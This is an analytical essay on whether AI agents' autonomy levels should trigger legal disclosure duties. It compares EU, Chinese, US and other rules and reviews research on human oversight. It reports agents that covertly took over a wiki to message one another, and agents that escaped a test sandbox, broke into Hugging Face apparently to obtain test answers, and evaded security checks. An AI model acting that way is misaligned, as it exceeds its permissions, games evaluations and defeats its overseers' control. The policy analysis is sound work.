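The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and AI models can both apply to them. The European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has some form of interface, which makes it a system too. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which helps to distinguish AI from ordinary software, but the Act's filing duties do not increase with the level of autonomy. Autonomy does affect how high-risk systems must be designed, because Article 14 requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

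Providers must register most listed high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the relevant purpose is the one the provider specifies. The Act's list includes scoring people's creditworthiness, so the credit assistant's provider would have to register it. The list also covers systems that authorities use to assess benefit claims, but not software that helps applicants fill in forms. It doesn't cover paying invoices or monitoring a company's ordinary servers either. Of the four example agents, only the one at L1 would be in the EU's database.

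That duty has not started yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them a few weeks before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

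According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems. If the status monitor caused a serious incident, Article 73 would not require its provider to report it, however independently the monitor ran.

### A model's autonomy as a criterion for systemic risk

Autonomy has a more direct role in the rules for models. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could harm the public or society on a large scale. Article 51, headed *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, provides two routes to that status:

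1. The model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
2. The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

For the second route, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The summary in the European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

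This criterion is the closest the Act comes to an autonomy trigger, but it differs greatly from a threshold at L4 because it has no scale and the Commission weighs autonomy against everything else on the list. It also applies to a model, perhaps before anyone has built an agent with it. Approval steps are usually part of the surrounding software or the customer's settings, so a model's own "level of autonomy" probably means how much it could do without help, which is closer to capability as defined here. The same model could run both the credit assistant at L1 and the status monitor at L5.

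The duties fall on the model's provider, so a company that builds an L5 agent on someone else's model has nothing to file under these rules, even if the Commission designated the model because of its autonomy.

Providers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to track and document incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept fixed deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

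These deadlines are hard to apply to strange behaviour by agents, as a recent report to the Commission shows. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message one another. They left about 18,000 posts over two months before outside researchers found them.

OpenAI has reported the case, but the Commission has not disclosed when it received the report, and it is unclear which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The case is alarming because the agents acted independently, but the code's deadlines depend on damage. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. As The Next Web points out, the code sets no obvious deadline for unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence.

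### China's classes of decision and its filing rules

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) and two other government bodies published a policy specifically for AI agents, the Implementation Opinions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it. The policy deals with autonomy and filing in separate parts.

Point 6 sorts decisions into three classes: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them. Because the classes apply to decisions, one agent can have decisions in all three. The company using the invoice agent might reserve changes to the payment limit for itself, require authorisation for payments above 500 euros, and leave smaller payments to the agent.

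The policy covers filing in point 11, which sorts agents by "application scenarios and potential impacts". In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide where agents may work. They can also use measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

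Point 11 doesn't mention the three classes of decision. An agent that acts alone in an office could therefore avoid filing, while one in a sensitive sector could need it even if a person authorises every step. The credit assistant decides nothing, but Geopolitechs expects agents for financial risk control to face strict filing and testing. The invoice agent spends money by itself but would probably get the lighter treatment because it does office work.

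Autonomy is still one of the reasons for the policy. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names high autonomy and elevated permissions as sources of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The right to know in point 6 could also become a disclosure duty that depends on autonomy, because it concerns what the agent did on its own. But that information would go to the user instead of an authority, and the text doesn't specify what the user must be told or when.

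The Opinions are a policy document that leaves most of the detail to later rules. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines". Many of the Opinions' points direct officials to study or explore something. Point 11 refers to measures "in accordance with laws", so a company probably has no new filing duty until a regulator imposes one on its sector.

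Further legislation may follow. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI laws. The Opinions also propose exploring registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. Such a platform could record an agent's autonomy level, but the Opinions don't propose this.

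### Registering consumer agents in the United States

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them online, for example by shopping or managing an account. The bill calls these "custodial user agents". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the special interfaces that large platforms would have to offer. The June draft defined a large platform as one with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months, according to DLA Piper (2026).

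Unlike most registration duties, this one would also benefit the provider, because large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms and report refusals to the FTC. Agents that identify themselves would be harder to block, which would weaken Perplexity's reason for keeping Comet unidentified. In return, providers would certify that they protect user data, follow the user's instructions and keep auditable records, among other duties. The FTC could remove providers that don't comply.

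The FTC might not have checked much of what a register like this contains. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* notes that the draft allowed registration by self-attestation. The bill also provides for certification by outside bodies, and certified providers would be presumed to comply.

Under the bill, an agent's autonomy would not affect who must register. The same duty would apply to an agent that asks its user about every purchase and one that reorders groceries all year without asking. Technical design matters more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. The bill was still before the Senate's commerce committee when the firm wrote.

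### State laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, defined as models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of such risks from internal use of their models. According to a California State Assembly analysis (2025), developers who meet only the computing threshold publish a less detailed transparency report.

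All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that this is different from telling the public. Under the legal text on CounselStack, the report needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to state how much supervision the model had.

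New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers based on computing power and company size. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically.

Autonomy affects which dangers a California developer must assess. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" or evading its developer's control. But a developer whose model only answers questions has the same filing duties as one whose model runs agents for days, provided both meet the thresholds for computing power and revenue.

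The federal government may limit these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Some members of Congress want more disclosure, including Representative Greg Casar, who called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

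### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Duty to the authority | Who bears it | Part autonomy plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the intended purpose | Registration and incident reports, from December 2027 at the earliest | Mostly the system's provider | Part of the definition of an AI system |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Capabilities, presumed above a computing threshold, or a Commission decision | Notification and incident reports | The model's provider | One criterion for the Commission's decision |
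| China's Opinions | Sector and potential impact | Filing and testing, where regulators require them | Left to regulators | Separate classes of decision, with no link to filing |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Acting for consumers through large platforms' interfaces | Registration with the FTC | The agent's provider | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Computing power and company size | Incident reports and, in California, summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The model's developer | In California, part of the definition of catastrophic risk |

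Singapore and the UK have not created a filing duty for agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes Singapore's approach as bottom-up and China's, which sets priorities for 19 areas of use, as top-down.

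The UK regulators in the DRCF consider that existing law already applies to agents. For instance, a company whose agent leaks personal data may have to report the breach to the ICO, whatever the agent's level of autonomy, just as it would if an employee had leaked the data. This approach avoids having to define an agent, but an authority may learn little about incidents that no existing law was written to cover.

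### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such work and put the agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They had no instruction to leave the environment or attack another company.

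About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face's platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which summarises the state's complaint. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

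Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. KQED found no other frontier developer that had publicly disclosed such a failure. The others may have had none or may have kept them private.

### Which rules required a report

The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems did not yet apply, and the Act doesn't list testing a model's hacking skills as a high-risk purpose anyway. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the reporting duty for models with systemic risk probably didn't apply either, because it covers models on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI identified the research model as the main driver, according to Axios'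 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The exemption may not cover the whole incident. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI might have had to report that model's part in it.

A model can also count as being on the market before anyone can buy it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a provider builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If OpenAI had used the research model in its daily work, the Commission could have argued that the reporting duty applied. OpenAI has the stronger argument about the test itself, because a test is harder to describe as putting a system into service.

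*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc's account, based on Bloomberg's reporting, mentions the theory that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the companies could be at fault even if they had no duty to report them.

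**The US states.** Arnold and Llerena doubt that state law required a report. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and this intrusion injured nobody. The fourth needs no injury, but the model must meet several conditions at once:

- It uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
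- The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, and Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that it was meant to bring out deception or an attack on a real company. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the financial harm was limited and any link to mass casualties is remote.

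The case for a report became stronger after July. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. That is better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A lawyer could use both facts to argue that the fourth category applied, but the outcome would be uncertain. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* concludes that none of the three state laws would have required a report.

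This uncertainty is a defect in a reporting rule. As Arnold and Llerena argue, an authority often needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, so the law shouldn't require anyone to establish those facts first. They would prefer the law to require reports on unexpected events, advanced capabilities in areas such as cyber and biology, and failures of safety or security.

California sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the suit is based on the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance rules, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If that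 is true, a duty covering only OpenAI's products would miss similar incidents at other labs.

### Why a tier for deployed products might have missed it

Suppose a law had required providers to register every deployed agent at L4 or above. OpenAI would have had to register some of its products, but not the research model, because the company had never released it. An entry for a product based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have described the version customers use, with its safety filters on, so the authority would have learned nothing about a test with the filters off.

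Extending the register to internal agents would not fully solve the problem. The agents in the test seem to have worked without anyone approving their steps, so they were probably close to L5. But Feng and colleagues exempt closed environments from their warning about L5 agents. OpenAI intended its test environment to be closed, so a law with the same exemption would not have covered these agents until they escaped.

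The escape changed the agents' agency more than their autonomy. Nobody was approving their actions before or after it, but afterwards they could reach another company's systems. A filing that gave only their autonomy level would have been the same before and after the escape. A more useful filing would have included what separated the agents from the internet and who was watching them.

Some existing rules cover models that a developer uses only internally. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments, but Arnold and Llerena warn that unless the law sets minimum requirements, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. They propose periodic reports on nonpublic models and would let companies combine and anonymise some of these reports. Warner's companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require secure testing before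 release but make incident reporting voluntary.

According to The Next Web's account of OpenAI's investigation, a team saw the models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May. After a second alert on 27 June, staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. If the law had required a report within 15 days whenever an agent left its test environment, an authority would have heard about the first escape by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It is uncertain whether the authority would have understood the warning better than OpenAI's staff did.

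## The argument for autonomy as a trigger, premise by premise

Neither the EU nor China nor the United States makes a disclosure duty for software agents start at an autonomy level, and a register of deployed products might have missed the intrusion into Hugging Face. A rule can miss some dangers and still be worth having, however. The case for an autonomy trigger rests on five premises:

1. Users, third parties and authorities lack information about agents that they need.
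2. The less a user takes part in an agent's work, the less likely anyone is to notice an error before it does harm.
3. Assessors can assign levels consistently enough for a legal duty to depend on them.
4. Most companies will not escape the duty by relabelling their agents or adding nominal approval steps.
5. People will use the information, and it is worth its cost.

If all five premises hold, disclosure duties should start or grow at some level of autonomy. The argument is appealing because a person who approves an agent's every step learns what it does and can tell others. If nobody approves the steps, a notice or a filing can give some of that knowledge to someone else.

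A disclosure duty that starts at L4 is much harder to defend than one that grows at L4. Starting there makes sense only if people need little information about agents below L4, which is false of the credit assistant. The case for a duty that grows requires only that people should know more about an agent that works unattended than about the same agent under close supervision.

### Missing information

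The 2025 AI Agent Index provides the best evidence for the first premise. Besides the empty safety fields, it shows that only 7 of 30 agents have both a stable user-agent string and published IP addresses, so a website can rarely confirm which agent is visiting. Six agents use strings that resemble Chrome's. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed".

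But missing information isn't always needed, and little is missing outside safety. Of the index's 1,350 fields, 227 are empty, and 135 of those concern safety. Of the 1,110 fields on other subjects, 92 are empty, or about 8%. Users can look up what most agents do and how to stop them, and people who set up an agent themselves can read its settings.

A supplier or a loan applicant can't read those settings, so the objection works only for users. Even the companies involved may not know enough. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses and a bank knows how it will use the model, but neither has the other's information. Commercial secrecy discourages them from sharing it. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so nobody could include them in a filing before the agent is running.

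The premise is sound for safety tests and for identification to websites, but these gaps exist at every level of autonomy. Safety information is missing more often for browser agents and enterprise platforms, which reach the highest levels, than for chat products, but even there 44% of the safety fields are empty. The premise therefore supports a disclosure duty for all agents better than one that starts at L4, though it gives some support to a duty that grows with the level.

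### More harm or later detection

People often defend the second premise with a different claim, that more autonomous agents do more harm, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people increase with autonomy. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research, sorted them by the values at stake, and judged how higher levels of autonomy affect each value. For example, an inaccurate model can lead a simple agent to choose the wrong tool, and an agent that takes many steps to make a chain of errors. They think that for other values, such as assistance to users, more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk.

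This is a plausible account of how harm could grow, but it doesn't measure how much harm has occurred. It also can't isolate the effect of autonomy, because agents at the top of their scale write and run new code, which gives them more agency as well. The kind of danger may also change from level to level. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues associate over-reliance with their level 1, where AI is a tool, and mass job losses with their level 4, where AI leads the work.

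The premise requires only that an unsupervised agent's errors are less likely to be caught. Such an agent can still do less harm overall than a supervised one. Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong and cost 100 euros each. The company loses 1,000 euros if nobody checks the payments, and 600 euros if a clerk catches four of the errors in time. With a better model that makes only five wrong payments, the company would lose 500 euros without a clerk.

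### What experiments show about supervisors

Older research on automation supports that claim. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

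That boundary is well below L4. The credit assistant would cross it if it also recommended which loans to refuse, even though the officer would still make every decision. The result therefore supports the premise but not a threshold at L4.

A weapons experiment more closely resembles the difference between L4 and L5. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon. With this arrangement, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This is evidence that keeping one decision can keep people alert, though faster responses don't show that people would notice the wrong income on a benefits form.

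Studies of AI agents show how much supervisors miss even when they take part. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the visible checks because of a defect, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

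Participants readily noticed the visible failures. But in 43 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they handed in the code without fixing it, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Participants who were more skilled in the programming language did better (beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%), but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

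A recent failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the difference remained significant after adjusting for difficulty.

The study did not compare autonomy levels, so it can't show how much error detection falls as human involvement decreases. Review did have some value, since participants resolved 28 hidden defects that nobody would have caught without it. The study also suggests that detection depends heavily on whether an error triggers a warning. If an L5 agent's errors trigger warnings and an L4 agent's errors look like finished work, people might catch the L5 agent's errors sooner.

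Showing supervisors more information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when reading a log of an agent's steps. A new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

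*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested user involvement more directly by letting people take part in an agent's planning, its execution of the plan, both or neither. Involvement in execution could help when the plan was good. But users easily trusted plans that only looked plausible, so users asked to approve an agent's plan may confidently approve a bad one.

### Automation bias and the overseer

Supervisors miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An approver has to judge each step as an expert would, follow the plan and remember earlier actions. But someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it, and so becomes worse at judging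 it.

If they are right, an agent can stay at L4 for years while the chance of catching its errors falls. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while it is working. That difference is real, but much of their evidence about AI's effects on skill consists of self-reports and early research on tasks such as essay writing. It remains uncertain how quickly approving an agent's work erodes a reviewer's skill.

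Speed alone can have the same effect, without any loss of skill. Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review them and people start approving actions by reflex. This can happen long before a failure reveals it.

Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may even introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Software can also do part of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. Counting only the user's involvement misses such checks.

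Most of these findings come from artificial tasks, a limitation that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticizes in the field generally. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on automation levels can predict what happens in complex workplaces at all. The premise is probably true as a tendency, because errors are harder to catch when nobody is looking for them. But the evidence doesn't show a sharp drop in detection at L4 or any other level.

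### Whether a level can carry a legal duty

The third premise looks weak at first. Nobody appears to have tested how well raters agree on L1 to L5, and some carmakers misreported driving levels even with a common standard. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels for controls inside companies but leaves open how to audit a claimed level. This admission is notable because Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes security guidance, and wants such levels to succeed.

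A legal duty with one threshold requires less agreement between raters than a full scale does. Suppose two raters differ by one level on 20 of 100 agents, and their disagreements are spread evenly across the four boundaries between L1 and L5. They would then disagree on only five agents at the boundary that triggers the duty. The real number would probably be higher, because companies would have a reason to design agents that fall just below the threshold.

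The choice of boundary can also make disputes easier to settle. Reavis insists that technical controls must enforce a limit, because a policy that confines an agent to test systems means little if the agent can still reach live ones. Under a law based on this principle, an approval step would count only if the software blocked the action until a person agreed, so instructing the model to ask first would not be enough. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, although the rule would be too strict for an agent that always asks without being forced to.

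For autonomy to trigger disclosure, someone also has to know how autonomous the agent is. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests it receives from a customer's agent into one session. A model's developer therefore can't report the agent's level. The deployer can at least report whether it has let the agent make payments or send or delete anything without approval.

The premise holds reasonably well when deployers have to answer one factual question that they can check in their own settings. It is much weaker when a provider has to place a configurable product on a five-level scale and risks a fine if an inspector disagrees.

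### Relabelling and empty approvals

Tesla stayed outside California's reporting rules by classifying its city-driving feature as SAE Level 2, and New York employers can conclude that their hiring tools don't influence decisions enough to be covered. Reclassifying an agent could be even easier. If the status monitor had to wait for an engineer to click "continue" once a day, it would no longer be an L5 agent, even if the engineer clicked without looking at anything.

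A threshold can make such empty approvals the cheapest choice. Suppose a law required any company whose agent pays invoices without approval to submit a yearly filing, at a cost of 5,000 euros. The invoice agent handles 10,000 small invoices a year, and a clerk costs 40 euros an hour. The company has three options:

| Option | Clerk's time per invoice | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| File and keep paying without approval | None | 5,000 euros |
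| Add a real check | 3 minutes | 20,000 euros |
| Add a click | 5 seconds | About 560 euros |

Unless the authority can tell a three-minute check from a five-second click, the law would encourage this company to choose the click. There would then be no useful oversight and no filing, and the clerk would be named as the approver of every wrong payment.

Approvals given without real review could also make agents worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that developers may treat approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident, oversimplified plans that are even harder to review properly.

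The strongest reply is to make companies prove that their approvals are real. Hsu and colleagues already require this of a financial firm that claims a person approves every material action. They also have a category for agents whose reliability a firm can make no claim about, and the firm must then fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. A law could similarly treat an approval step as absent until the deployer provides evidence that people use it properly.

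Without such a rule, companies may prefer not to know how well their oversight works. Reed and colleagues point out that minimal monitoring lets a company plausibly claim ignorance, while careful monitoring creates evidence against the company and obliges it to intervene. Counting missing evidence against the company would remove the advantage of not knowing.

Companies could still manipulate the evidence. If long review times counted as proof, managers could tell clerks to wait three minutes before clicking. Tests with planted errors are harder to fake because a reviewer has to find the error, but a company could plant obvious ones, so an outside assessor would have to choose some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff rather than to improve oversight.

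Lawmakers could also give companies less reason to hide an agent's autonomy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for registering agents in tiers, modelled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, the responsible deployer, its access to data and its autonomy classification, and would bring legal protections. Because autonomy is only one entry, a company would gain less by understating it, provided the protections didn't depend on a low autonomy level.

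No company has yet been subject to an autonomy tier for software agents, so any forecast relies on analogies. If the rule only sets a threshold, the premise is probably false for agents whose approval steps are easy to add. It becomes plausible when the deployer bears the burden of proof and is a bank or other large firm that already keeps detailed logs, but less so for a shop with one employee.

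### Whether anyone would use the information

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest case against mandatory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that lawmakers keep adding disclosure duties because each one seems to cost little and meets little resistance, but the people the duties are meant to help often don't read, understand or use the information. Notices also accumulate, and someone who reads one carefully may ignore the twentieth.

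This objection is serious for notices about autonomy. "This agent operates at L4" is useless to anyone who doesn't know the scale, and most suppliers and benefits clerks won't know it. They would learn much more from "This agent can spend up to 500 euros without asking anyone", which doesn't require assigning the agent a level.

Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman partly agree in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014). They find that limited attention and biased judgments of probability can weaken or even reverse the effect of disclosure. But disclosure often changes the behaviour of the people who must disclose, for better or worse, even when it has little effect on readers. A provider that must publish a list of everything its agent does without approval might remove an embarrassing item by adding a proper safeguard, or by adding a token approval step.

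The evidence for the best-known example of this effect is weaker than it once seemed. Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data and methods, and the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit the city before the grades began. If a simple letter grade has no proven effect on illness, lawmakers shouldn't assume that a more technical label for agents would prevent harm.

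Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism mainly concerns ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions. An authority, by contrast, employs staff to read filings and can combine reports that would mean little separately. Aviation shows that this can work. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others for the US aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, and NASA's analysts use the reports to issue safety alerts.

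A duty to report "serious agent errors" would probably leave many of them unreported unless it listed concrete events, such as a payment to the wrong recipient. Hospitals have had this problem. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missed cases, staff did not think they had to report the event.

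Reed and colleagues doubt that authorities can learn much from past incidents with agents. An agent's decisions vary from run to run, so a single breach may be weak evidence of what the same service will do next. They also think that the necessary expertise is scarce and that authorities will need live access to logs and software that helps supervise agents. Microsoft funded their research, but their proposals would subject suppliers such as Microsoft to more regulation, so the funding doesn't obviously explain their conclusions.

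Incident reporting can still be useful, even though their point about single breaches is fair. Pilots don't behave identically on every flight either, yet many reports about the same confusing display can reveal a design fault. In Propel's test, two different agents both ticked a legal confirmation on the applicant's behalf. An authority that received a hundred such reports could see that the providers should block the action, without having to predict what any one agent would do next.

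The remaining issue is cost. Suppose a filing costs a company 1,000 euros, and one filing in 200 leads an authority to prevent some harm. The filings pay for themselves only if each success prevents more than 200,000 euros of harm, before counting the authority's own costs. That is possible for agents that grant loans but unlikely for status monitors that write logs, however autonomous they are. The fifth premise is therefore plausible if the reports cover high-stakes agents and experts read them, but weak if autonomy alone determines which agents must be reported.

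### Who holds which position

Much of the support for autonomy levels comes from people who want to use them for something other than a legal threshold for disclosure.

| Position | Holder | Use of autonomy levels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent certificates | Feng and colleagues | The certificate states an agent's maximum level |
| Structured reporting may be needed | Staufer and colleagues | They describe agents by level but propose no threshold |
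| Registration in tiers | Werbach | The classification is one entry in the register |
| Stricter internal controls at higher levels | Reavis; Liu and colleagues | Levels help determine the controls |
| No fully autonomous agents | Mitchell and colleagues | The top level marks what nobody should build |
| No required form of user involvement yet | Anthropic | None in law |
| More exchange of information across the supply chain | Reed and colleagues | No threshold |

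Feng and colleagues want developers and auditors to use certificates to decide what to examine. Evaluators might concentrate on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and test the parts of L2 and L3 agents that determine when and how to ask the user for feedback. This approach fits a disclosure duty whose content changes with the level better than one that exempts all agents below a certain level.

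Reavis proposes that an agent's autonomy level should affect who must authorise it and how often the company reviews it. A system that needs approval for every action might be reviewed once a year, while one that runs with minimal supervision might be reviewed every week. But Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and wants controls to depend on what the agent can do as well. Liu and colleagues also call for more rigorous controls at higher levels, for agents that organisations build themselves. A company can revise these decisions within a day, so a borderline classification matters much less than it would in a statute.

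Mitchell and colleagues would consider disclosure inadequate for fully autonomous agents, because a filing might make an agent look acceptable when, in their view, nobody should have developed it. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. But the 2026 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi gives a reason to worry about those systems too, since human reviewers may gradually lose the ability to exercise that control. The two positions are compatible only if companies also invest in training, breaks and tools that keep reviewers alert.

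Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction and that lawmakers should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. A company could still report that its agent works without approvals and explain how staff monitor it. But a tier that reduced a company's duties whenever it added approval steps would encourage the pattern Anthropic warns against, even without requiring it.

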